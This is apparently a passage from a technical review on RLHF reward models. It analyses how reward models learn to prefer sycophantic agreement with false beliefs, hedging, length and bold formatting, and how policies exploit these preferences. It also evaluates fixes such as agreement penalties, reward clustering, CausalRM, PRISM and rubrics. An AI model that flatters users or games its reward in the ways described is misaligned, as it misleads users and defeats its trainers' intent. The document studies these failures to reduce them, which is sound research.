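The covariance is calculated over the starting policy's own responses without holding anything fixed, so a behaviour can spread even when the reward model doesn't rely on it. If answers with lists also tend to be more thorough, and the reward model scores thorough answers higher, lists will become more common. This could explain the result with the indifferent reward model.

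Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's responses that agree with a false belief, and $m_0$ the average over those that correct it. Agreement rises exactly when $m_1>m_0$. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting policy agrees. Suppose agreeing responses always score one point more than correcting ones and $\beta=0.5$. A policy that starts out agreeing 50 per cent of the time ends up agreeing 88 per cent of the time, but one that starts at 1 per cent reaches only 7 per cent.

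When optimization is weak, the condition reduces to comparing average rewards, but under strong optimization, rare responses with very high scores can reverse the result. Shapira and colleagues give a construction in which every agreeing response scores 1, while correcting responses usually score 0 and occasionally score much more. If one correcting response in ten scores 3 and the starting policy agrees half the time, agreement rises to 55 per cent under weaker optimization ($\beta=2$) but falls to 15 per cent under stronger optimization ($\beta=0.5$), because the policy then favours the few high-scoring corrections. An audit that compares only average scores would wrongly predict that agreement also rises at $\beta=0.5$.

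### The annotators' part

Where does the gap in average reward come from? Take all pairs with one agreeing response $y_1$ and one correcting response $y_0$, and let $P(y_1\succ y_0)$ be the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing one. Shapira and colleagues define the annotators' bias as the average log-odds,

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

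If the annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the gap in average reward equals $B(x)$.

$B(x)$ can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose annotators choose an agreeing response over a correction 65 per cent of the time for four fifths of the agreeing responses, but only 5 per cent of the time for the remaining fifth, which endorse something dangerous. Agreement wins 53 per cent of the comparisons, but $B(x)$ is −0.09 because the strong rejections of the dangerous responses outweigh the mild preferences for the others.

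The guarantee weakens when annotators do not follow Bradley–Terry. If the reward model's predicted probabilities are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, and all probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the gap in average reward is at least $B(x)-\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$. With an error of 0.02 and probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, the bias must exceed 0.22 (choosing agreement about 56 per cent of the time) to guarantee that the reward favours agreement. The paper gives an example with a bias of 0.32 and a reward gap of −0.07.

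Calling $B(x)$ a bias towards agreement assumes that agreeing and non-agreeing responses are otherwise alike. If agreeing responses are also friendlier, $B(x)$ includes the annotators' taste for friendliness. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may reward supportive answers, or may share the user's misconception. The second possibility leads them to conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also labels the responses. Developers could test this by having the prompt writers and a separate group label the same pairs.

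### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models favour agreement, using questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and other datasets with known answers. Some prompts add a tentative suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is …, but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

Each prompt had 64 responses generated under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons, scored the responses. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the responses meant to support the user had the higher average score. This rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer and was similar across the reward models.

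The two instructions probably also changed the tone of the responses. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment, so some of the tilt may be a preference for encouraging language. Some prompts are questionable tests of sycophancy. In one example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a false belief, and in one of the listed templates the user suggests the correct answer. If the 30 to 40 per cent includes such prompts, some of the measured tilt is harmless.

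The next experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour, using best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ responses and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. This match was likely because the same reward model measured the gaps and picked the responses, but it was not guaranteed, since the gaps were measured on responses that another model wrote under explicit instructions. The result suggests that developers can predict which way a policy will drift by measuring tilt on responses constructed with a different model.

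The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker. A public model trained with PPO agreed with users more often than the model it started from. The reward model's measured preference doesn't explain this by itself, since it favoured correcting the user on most prompts. The change in agreement depends on the size of the reward gap between agreeing and correcting on each prompt and on how often the starting model agrees, and counting the positive gaps doesn't measure either.

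### A policy that agrees no more than before

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the unconstrained optimum. There is exactly one, and developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing response:

$$\lambda(x)=\max\Big\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}.$$

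In the earlier example, this gives a hedging penalty of exactly 1.0, equal to the reward for hedging. At $\beta=0.2$, the corrected policy would be right 99.99 per cent of the time and would hedge 10 per cent of the time, the same hedging rate as at the start.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. Both versions require a detector for agreement and a way to recognize false beliefs. The second requirement is awkward because a system that could reliably recognize false beliefs could also help label the preference data correctly. The detector will also make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit, for example by endorsing a belief through selective framing. A length penalty works the same way, but length is far easier to detect.

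The constraint also preserves the starting model's sycophancy, so a model that starts out agreeing with half of all false beliefs will still agree with half of them. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with their correction, so they did not measure how much it would worsen other qualities. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ sampling by subtracting a signal for agreement.

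### Why accuracy is a poor guide to training

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of preference pairs. The reward model in the hedging example would score 100 per cent on such a benchmark, but its optimal policy at $\beta=0.2$ hedges 94 per cent of the time.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the distance between scores, which affects how fast a policy learns. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO compare each response's reward with the policy's average, so a policy learns slowly if all its likely responses have nearly the same score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that, for these methods, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward over the starting policy's responses.

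The experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a separate reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for the true reward. Reward models were trained on different mixtures of responses from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback. An additional reward kept the true ranking but squeezed the scores together. All the rewards had a common scale.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
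|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the learned rewards raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. Over longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a learned reward, and it sometimes fell.

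After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of rewards, and Razin and colleagues warn that the negative correlation depends on their choice of rewards, which included the squeezed reward.

High reward variance is useful only if it comes from differences in quality. In the hedging example, correctness accounts for 89 per cent of the variance in reward over the starting policy's responses, but hedging accounts for 80 per cent over the responses of the optimal policy at $\beta=0.5$. Razin and colleagues found something similar with RM-Gemma-2B, a public reward model. It had the highest variance for every starting policy they tried and produced the largest rise in its own score, but its low accuracy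 kept the true reward from rising as much.

A follow-up, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), trained four language models on 13 reward models each. It also adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore a wrong ranking when the worse responses all score below the policy's average, since training will rarely make such responses more common. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but no version's correlation with that gain was above 0.4, and some were negative.

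Part of the reason is that the effect of an error depends on what the policy already tends to write. Shang and colleagues show that a policy can stall on a mediocre response if that response starts out much more likely than the best one. Giving the mediocre response too low a score can then speed up learning. In one of their experiments, each prompt had two requirements, and giving half credit for meeting one could lead the policy to learn only the easier one. A policy might also stall on hedged answers that earn a middling score, far from the optimum in the formula.

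Both studies mainly use ArmoRM as the true reward, but in tests by Zhang and colleagues, ArmoRM scored the version with bold text higher in 98 per cent of otherwise identical pairs. Some of the measured gain in "true" reward could therefore come from formatting. However, Shang and colleagues found similar trends with a different reward model and with a GPT model as judge.

### Evidence from benchmarks and larger training runs

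Benchmark accuracy predicts results better for best-of-$N$ sampling, which uses only the ranking of the responses, than for RLHF. *RewardBench 2* compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with their results in best-of-$N$ sampling and found that the scores predicted the results well. In RLHF, the result also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) claims that its scores correlate with both best-of-$N$ and PPO results much better than other benchmarks' scores do.

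Reward models with similar scores can produce very different policies. *R-Align* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B as generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment. They had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in training with either one. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

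*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that reward models with higher scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, did not necessarily produce better policies. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

Which reward model looks better can depend on when policy training stops. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares two policies, one trained with a reward model that had been trained to judge and the other with the off-the-shelf version of the same model. Both reward models reasoned before giving a verdict. The first policy's Elo rating peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the second policy's was 542. Developers who compared only those last checkpoints would have chosen the off-the-shelf reward model,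 although the trained one had produced the better policy earlier in the run.

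## Trials of coarser and separate reward scores

GRPO divides the reward differences between responses to the same prompt by the standard deviation of those rewards. Suppose all eight sampled answers are correct, four of them hedge, and nothing else affects the scores. The policy then gets the same push towards hedging whether a hedge adds 0.9 points or 0.009. Discretization replaces the continuous score with a few levels, with the aim of giving all eight answers the same reward so that there is no push.

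### Why a coarser score can be better

Viswanathan and colleagues write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=s\,u(x,y)+d+\eta(x,y),$$

where $u$ is a whole-number quality level, $s$ is the number of points per level, $d$ is a constant, and $\eta$ is the part of the score that has nothing to do with quality. They assume that $|\eta|<s/2$, so the reward ranks unequal responses perfectly but still separates equally good ones.

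If $\eta$ is spread evenly over its range, the specificity at a tolerance of $\epsilon$ quality steps is again $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$. The discriminative ability between neighbouring levels is

$$D(\epsilon)=1-\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{2}.$$

Raising the tolerance $\epsilon$ turns more spurious differences into ties, but also some real ones. For the raw score, the average of the two measures is $\tfrac12+\epsilon-\tfrac34\epsilon^2$, which peaks at 5/6 when $\epsilon=2/3$.

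A threshold can do better if it is in the right place. Responses scoring above it get a reward of 1, and those below it get 0. With two quality levels, a threshold halfway between their average scores gives every good response a 1 and every bad one a 0, so both measures equal 1. If the threshold is three quarters of the way up, a quarter of the good responses fall below it, and 37.5 per cent of pairs of good responses get different rewards.

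### When the spurious part is too large

The invented reward model in the audit example gave on average 1.7 points for a correct answer and 1.0 for a hedged one. Suppose these effects simply add up, and compare a second reward model that gives 2.0 points for hedging:

| Answer | Hedging worth 1.0 | Hedging worth 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, hedged | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct, plain | 1.7 | 1.7 |
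| Correct, hedged | 2.7 | 3.7 |

The first reward model scores hedged answers 0.5 points above the average for their quality level and plain answers 0.5 points below it. This is less than half a quality step (0.85), so the assumption holds, and a threshold at the midpoint of 1.35 rewards both correct answers and neither wrong one. In the second model the shift is 1.0 points, which is more than 0.85, so the assumption fails. A threshold at the new midpoint of 1.85 rewards both hedged answers and neither plain one, so the discretized reward depends on hedging and no longer on correctness.

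A policy can also make the assumption false during training. If each extra "possibly" adds a point, a wrong answer with two of them also crosses the first model's threshold.

Viswanathan and colleagues also analyse normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit. The result then depends on how large a quality step is compared with the noise. Their formulas give these percentages:

| Quality step, in standard deviations of noise | Discriminative ability with threshold | Specificity with threshold | Average with threshold | Best average for raw score |
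|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8 | 57.3 | 52.6 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 70.8 | 73.3 | 72.0 | 67.7 |
| 4 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 89.1 |

They prove that the threshold has the higher average at every tolerance below one quality step. The advantage is small when the noise is as large as the step, and it disappears when there is hardly any noise to remove.

The average also gives ties and rankings equal importance, which may not suit every use. With a step of two standard deviations, the raw score ranks 92.1 per cent of unequal pairs correctly if every difference in score counts. The threshold ranks only 70.8 per cent correctly, but it treats most of the others as ties and reverses 2.5 per cent, against 7.9 per cent for the raw score.

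### Grouping scores without knowing the quality levels

Developers don't know where the quality levels lie, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate groups from the scores themselves. Their method, reward clustering, needs no retraining of the reward model. It starts by scoring each response several times with dropout, which switches off a random 2 per cent of the network's units on each pass. The spread of these scores gives a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each response. If $\mu_i$ is the response's expected score and errors are normal and independent, the probability that two scores lie within $\Delta$ of each other is

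$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The algorithm then merges responses into clusters by complete linkage, which means that every pair in a cluster must pass the test, not just neighbouring pairs. The test is that the probability exceeds a chosen minimum $p^*$. Finally, the clusters get whole-number rewards in order of their average score.

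Take the seven Wimbledon answers from the audit section, which Skywork V1 scored between −1.3 and −21.9. For this reward model the researchers used $\Delta=10$ and $p^*=0.8$. If dropout gave every score a standard deviation of 2 (an invented figure), two scores would count as equivalent when they were less than about 7.6 points apart. The algorithm would form two clusters:

- **Reward 1:** Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh, who all won titles.
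- **Reward 0:** Cabal and Farah, who won a title, and Sock and Hingis, who did not.

Hsieh no longer scores 6.5 points below her doubles partner. But Cabal, whose raw score was above those of both wrong answers, now ties with them. Farah's raw score was already below Sock's, so no grouping that preserves the order of the scores could have put him above Sock.

Clustering also needs a stricter condition than the ideal threshold does. To guarantee that equally good responses are always closer together than unequal ones, the spurious part must be below a quarter of a quality step, rather than half. When hedging is worth 1.0 in the table of invented scores, the two closest scores are 1.0, for a wrong answer, and 1.7, for a correct one. If the algorithm merges only those two, the four answers get rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, so hedging earns as much as correctness, although it earned less in the raw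 scores.

The role of dropout is uncertain too. It measures how much a score varies when parts of the network are missing, and a reward model that has learned to reward hedging may do so very consistently. The variance would then be small, and $\Delta$ would decide which responses merge. Viswanathan and colleagues found that using 3, 4, 8 or 12 passes made almost no difference. They didn't include a baseline that clusters by distance alone, and that comparison would show whether the variance estimate contributes anything.

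### Effects on the benchmark of ties

On the Ties subset of *RewardBench 2*, clustering traded discriminative ability for specificity with all four reward models:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 → 97.4 | 42.4 → 52.5 | 70.8 → 74.9 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 71.7 → 73.2 |
| GRM | 97.0 → 82.6 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 69.2 → 80.6 |
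| ArmoRM | 93.3 → 85.4 | 35.4 → 56.0 | 64.4 → 70.7 |

GRM changed the most in both directions. The share of prompts on which it scored every correct response above every incorrect one fell from 83.3 to 35.3 per cent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how developers use the scores. Those who pick the single best of many responses lose information, but those who train with GRPO may prefer a tie to a misleading difference.

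The size of the gain for Skywork V1 is in doubt. In the test of different numbers of dropout passes, the clustered version has a specificity of 43.6 with the default four passes, not 52.5, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The settings also rest on little evidence, because Viswanathan and colleagues chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ for each reward model using 13 handwritten prompts.

Simpler methods did worse. Averaging four dropout scores left specificity unchanged or lowered it. Splitting each prompt's responses at the median score raised specificity to around 60 but reduced discriminative ability to about 67, because the median separates good responses from bad ones only if half the responses are good.

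### Clustering and clipping in the hedging experiment

In the planted experiment, a tenth or a fifth of the preference pairs rewarded hedging. Policies trained on clustered scores hedged somewhat more but kept following instructions. With the 80/20 data, the policy trained on clustered scores answered the riddle with an unqualified "I am a Casino" at both step 64 and step 112. By step 112, the policy trained on raw scores was adding "possibly" to nearly everything.

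Viswanathan and colleagues also tried clipping, which limits the most extreme fifth of the scores. It worked well with the 90/10 data but very badly with the 80/20 data. They suggest that when the spurious reward has more weight, clipping harms performance on the primary objective instead of limiting the exploit.

The invented scores show how this could happen if clipping is harsher than in the experiment and moves the highest and lowest of the four scores to the nearest remaining one. With hedging worth 1.0, both wrong answers then score 1.0 and both correct ones 1.7, so the bonus for hedging disappears. With hedging worth 2.0, both plain answers score 1.7 and both hedged ones 2.0, so only the bonus for hedging remains. In this second case, clustering would merge the middle two scores and give rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2. These still reward correctness as well as hedging, which may be why clustering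 did not fail in the same way.

### Policies trained with existing reward models

The more realistic trial used the four public reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 60,000 prompts, half about instructions and mathematics and half from real conversations. They tested two strengths of KL penalty and ran each setting three times. Three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores. They report that clustering led to significantly better results in 10 comparisons and significantly worse results in none.

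"Significantly" means by more than one standard deviation over three runs, which is a low bar for an improvement. Even so, ten gains and no losses would be a lopsided result if the scores were interchangeable. But the rule also hides some losses, for example on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the starting model scores 47.2.

| Reward model | Weak penalty ($\beta=0.01$) | Strong penalty ($\beta=0.05$) |
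|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 → 49.6 | 51.9 → 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 → 47.8 | 51.6 → 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 → 45.9 | 48.5 → 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 → 38.0 | 20.8 → 45.1 |

With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, clustering lowered the average by 18 points, which doesn't count as significant because the standard deviation was 28.3. One of the three runs collapsed, and its policy answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. The average and standard deviation imply that this run scored close to zero and the other two about 50. The same failure occurred in training on raw scores, so clustering didn't prevent it but may not have caused it.

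Much of the benefit of clustering came from reducing how much the policy deteriorated during training. With the weak penalty, clustering helped most for ArmoRM and GRM, but the policy still ended up worse than it started. The Skywork models produced better policies even without clustering, and clustering made little difference for them in the runs that did not collapse.

Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that coarser rewards may slow learning and reduce a policy's peak ability. They cite a concurrent proposal by Afsharrad and colleagues (2026) that gets its levels from annotators, who record how much better the preferred response is. Those levels would at least reflect someone's judgment of quality, though an annotator who likes hedging could record a larger difference for a hedged answer.

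### One output for each objective

Developers can also try to separate a mixed score into its parts instead of coarsening it. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), estimates several objectives separately and combines them into one reward, so developers can see how much weight each objective gets. However, ArmoRM still had spurious preferences. It had the lowest specificity of the four reward models above, and it almost always preferred bold text in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

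Giving a feature its own output makes it removable from the reward only if the other outputs don't also depend on it. Suppose annotators rate longer answers as more helpful than they are, so that each unit of length adds 0.3 points to their helpfulness ratings. A reward model with one output for helpfulness and another for length could reproduce those ratings exactly. Even if the length output were then given zero weight, the helpfulness output would still add 0.3 points per unit of length.

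ODIN, a 2024 design, tries to deal with this directly by using one output for quality and one for length, and training the policy on the quality output alone. Comparisons alone cannot determine how to split the reward between the two outputs, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on their total. For example, moving 0.3 points per unit of length from one output to the other leaves the total unchanged. The training objective therefore needs another requirement, such as that the quality output must not correlate with length.

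That requirement distorts the score when length really does correlate with quality. Suppose again that two features, here quality $q$ and length $s$, each have variance 1 and that their correlation is 0.5. A perfect measure of quality would then have a correlation of 0.5 with length. The score $q-0.5s$ has no correlation with length, but it deducts half a point for each unit of length at the same quality, so a policy could raise it by cutting words. A score can therefore rely on a feature even when its correlation with that feature is zero.

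### Splitting the model's internal representation

ODIN's designers had to name length in advance. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe a design, CausalRM, that needs no such list. It compresses the language model's representation of a response into two sets of numbers, a "causal" set of 128 and a "non-causal" set of 512. Four mechanisms shape them:

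- The reward is a linear function of the causal set alone.
- A second output tries to predict the preference from the non-causal set, and the training signal to the representation is reversed, so the set becomes as useless for this prediction as possible.
- A decoder has to reconstruct the original representation from both sets together, so that information about the response does not simply vanish.
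- A penalty on each set limits how much information it can hold.

In the most direct test, the researchers put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80 per cent of preferred responses and 20 per cent of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, the phrase appeared in front of 30 per cent of both kinds, so it no longer indicated which response was preferred. With the phrase planted, an ordinary reward model's accuracy on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data fell from 70.6 to 59.2 per cent, while CausalRM's fell only from 72.3 to 70.6 per cent.

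The ordinary model's result is close to that of a model that relies completely on the phrase. If the phrase appears independently in each response, exactly one response has it in 42 per cent of the test pairs. A model that always chose the response with the phrase would be right on half of those pairs and about 62 per cent of all pairs.

It is less clear why the phrase has less effect on CausalRM. The phrase helped to predict the labels in training, and the reversed signal removes whatever predicts the labels from the non-causal set. That should push the phrase towards the causal set, where it can affect the reward. The two limits on information may keep it out, since accuracy on the test fell to 46.0 per cent when Yang and colleagues removed both. But no part of the objective marks the phrase as unwanted or the content as wanted, so the names "causal" and "non-causal" describe what each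 set is meant to contain, which may differ from what it does contain.

Yang and colleagues also compared scores for mathematical solutions of different lengths. They averaged the normalized reward within each length group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for another method configured to control for length. CausalRM's figure rose to 0.14 without the split. The measure is correlational, because longer solutions may also answer harder questions, and the ODIN figure comes from researchers proposing a competing method.

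Policies trained with CausalRM did well in mathematics:

| Reward model | Accuracy on problems like the training data | Accuracy on other problems |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 66.9 | 80.0 |
| Ordinary | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| InfoRM | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| GoalRM | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| CausalRM | 74.0 | 89.6 |

GoalRM, which uses a contrastive objective but doesn't separate causal from non-causal features, achieved most of the same gain over the ordinary reward model. The separation may therefore account for only about a point of the gain.

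InfoRM limits information in a similar way to CausalRM but has only one set of numbers. Policies trained with it began to leave out the marked final answer that the grader checks. A bottleneck designed to discard irrelevant information may also discard something that matters. The problem was hard to see from accuracy on preference pairs, where InfoRM's 66.1 per cent was close to the ordinary model's 67.9.

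### Penalizing a list of shortcuts

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, return to naming the unwanted features, but handle several at once. Their method is called PRISM, like the unrelated preference dataset. Simple programs measure length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. The loss for a pair is then

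$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,w)-r(x,l)-\lambda_1 K\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j \mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2.$$

$\Phi_j$ is the measurement of feature $j$. $K$ lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when the two responses are alike in all the measured features, so the model must score the preferred response higher by a slightly larger margin when none of these features could explain the preference. The last term penalizes correlation between the reward and each feature within a training batch.

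The first adjustment is tiny, since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1 and the size of the update for a pair with equal scores therefore rises by at most 5 per cent. Most of any effect probably comes from the correlation penalty, but a score that is uncorrelated with a feature can still rely on it. The list is also odd, because most designers would want the reward to correlate with helpfulness.

PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an ordinary reward model of the same size from RLHFlow, the project that assembled the training data. Ye and colleagues report that on RM-Bench, another benchmark of preference pairs, PRISM's scores barely correlate with length, tone or sycophancy.

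PRISM's RM-Bench results are less encouraging when broken down by difficulty. In the easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the hard pairs the wrong response does. PRISM was right on 90.6 per cent of the easy pairs but only 46.9 per cent of the hard ones, where guessing would have done better. This gap of about 44 percentage points is slightly larger than the 42 points for a Skywork model without PRISM's penalties. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B had a gap of 31 points. PRISM therefore still seems to follow style, perhaps through formatting or other features that the penalties did not cover.

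### Checklists and rubrics

A rubric separates the objectives in words. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, have a language model write criteria for each prompt, such as logical flow or conciseness, before it scores any response. It then scores the response on each criterion, and the total is a weighted sum:

$$S(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\beta_j\,s_j(x,y).$$

In their example, a student asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe. A reward model that has learned to reward lists may favour a shallow outline, whereas a criterion about depth would direct attention to the argument. To avoid the cost of using GPT-4 each time, the researchers also trained smaller models to write and apply the criteria.

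CARMO's case against fixed rubrics includes a theorem that, for any finite list of criteria, some possible true reward exists that no weighted sum of the criteria predicts better than a constant does. This is correct, but it also applies to a list written for one prompt. A second theorem shows that relevant criteria predict quality better than a mixture of relevant and spurious ones, but it assumes that CARMO's criteria are the relevant ones. The advantage of writing new criteria for each prompt therefore depends on how well the language model chooses them, which has to be tested. CARMO improved results on RewardBench by 2.1 per cent when the judging model had no task-specific training.

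Gupta and colleagues argue that explicit criteria make the judge attend only to the features named in them. But the judge still has to assess depth and completeness, and length could influence those assessments. Suppose padding an answer raises its score by one point on "depth" and one on "completeness", each with a weight of 0.2. The total rises by 0.4 points, although the rubric gives length no weight.

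A rubric does make this easier to trace. Developers can add padding to an answer, score it again and see which criteria's scores change. They could then reword "depth" to ask for a specific piece of reasoning, or lower its weight, though this might also reduce the reward for answers that are long because they explain more.
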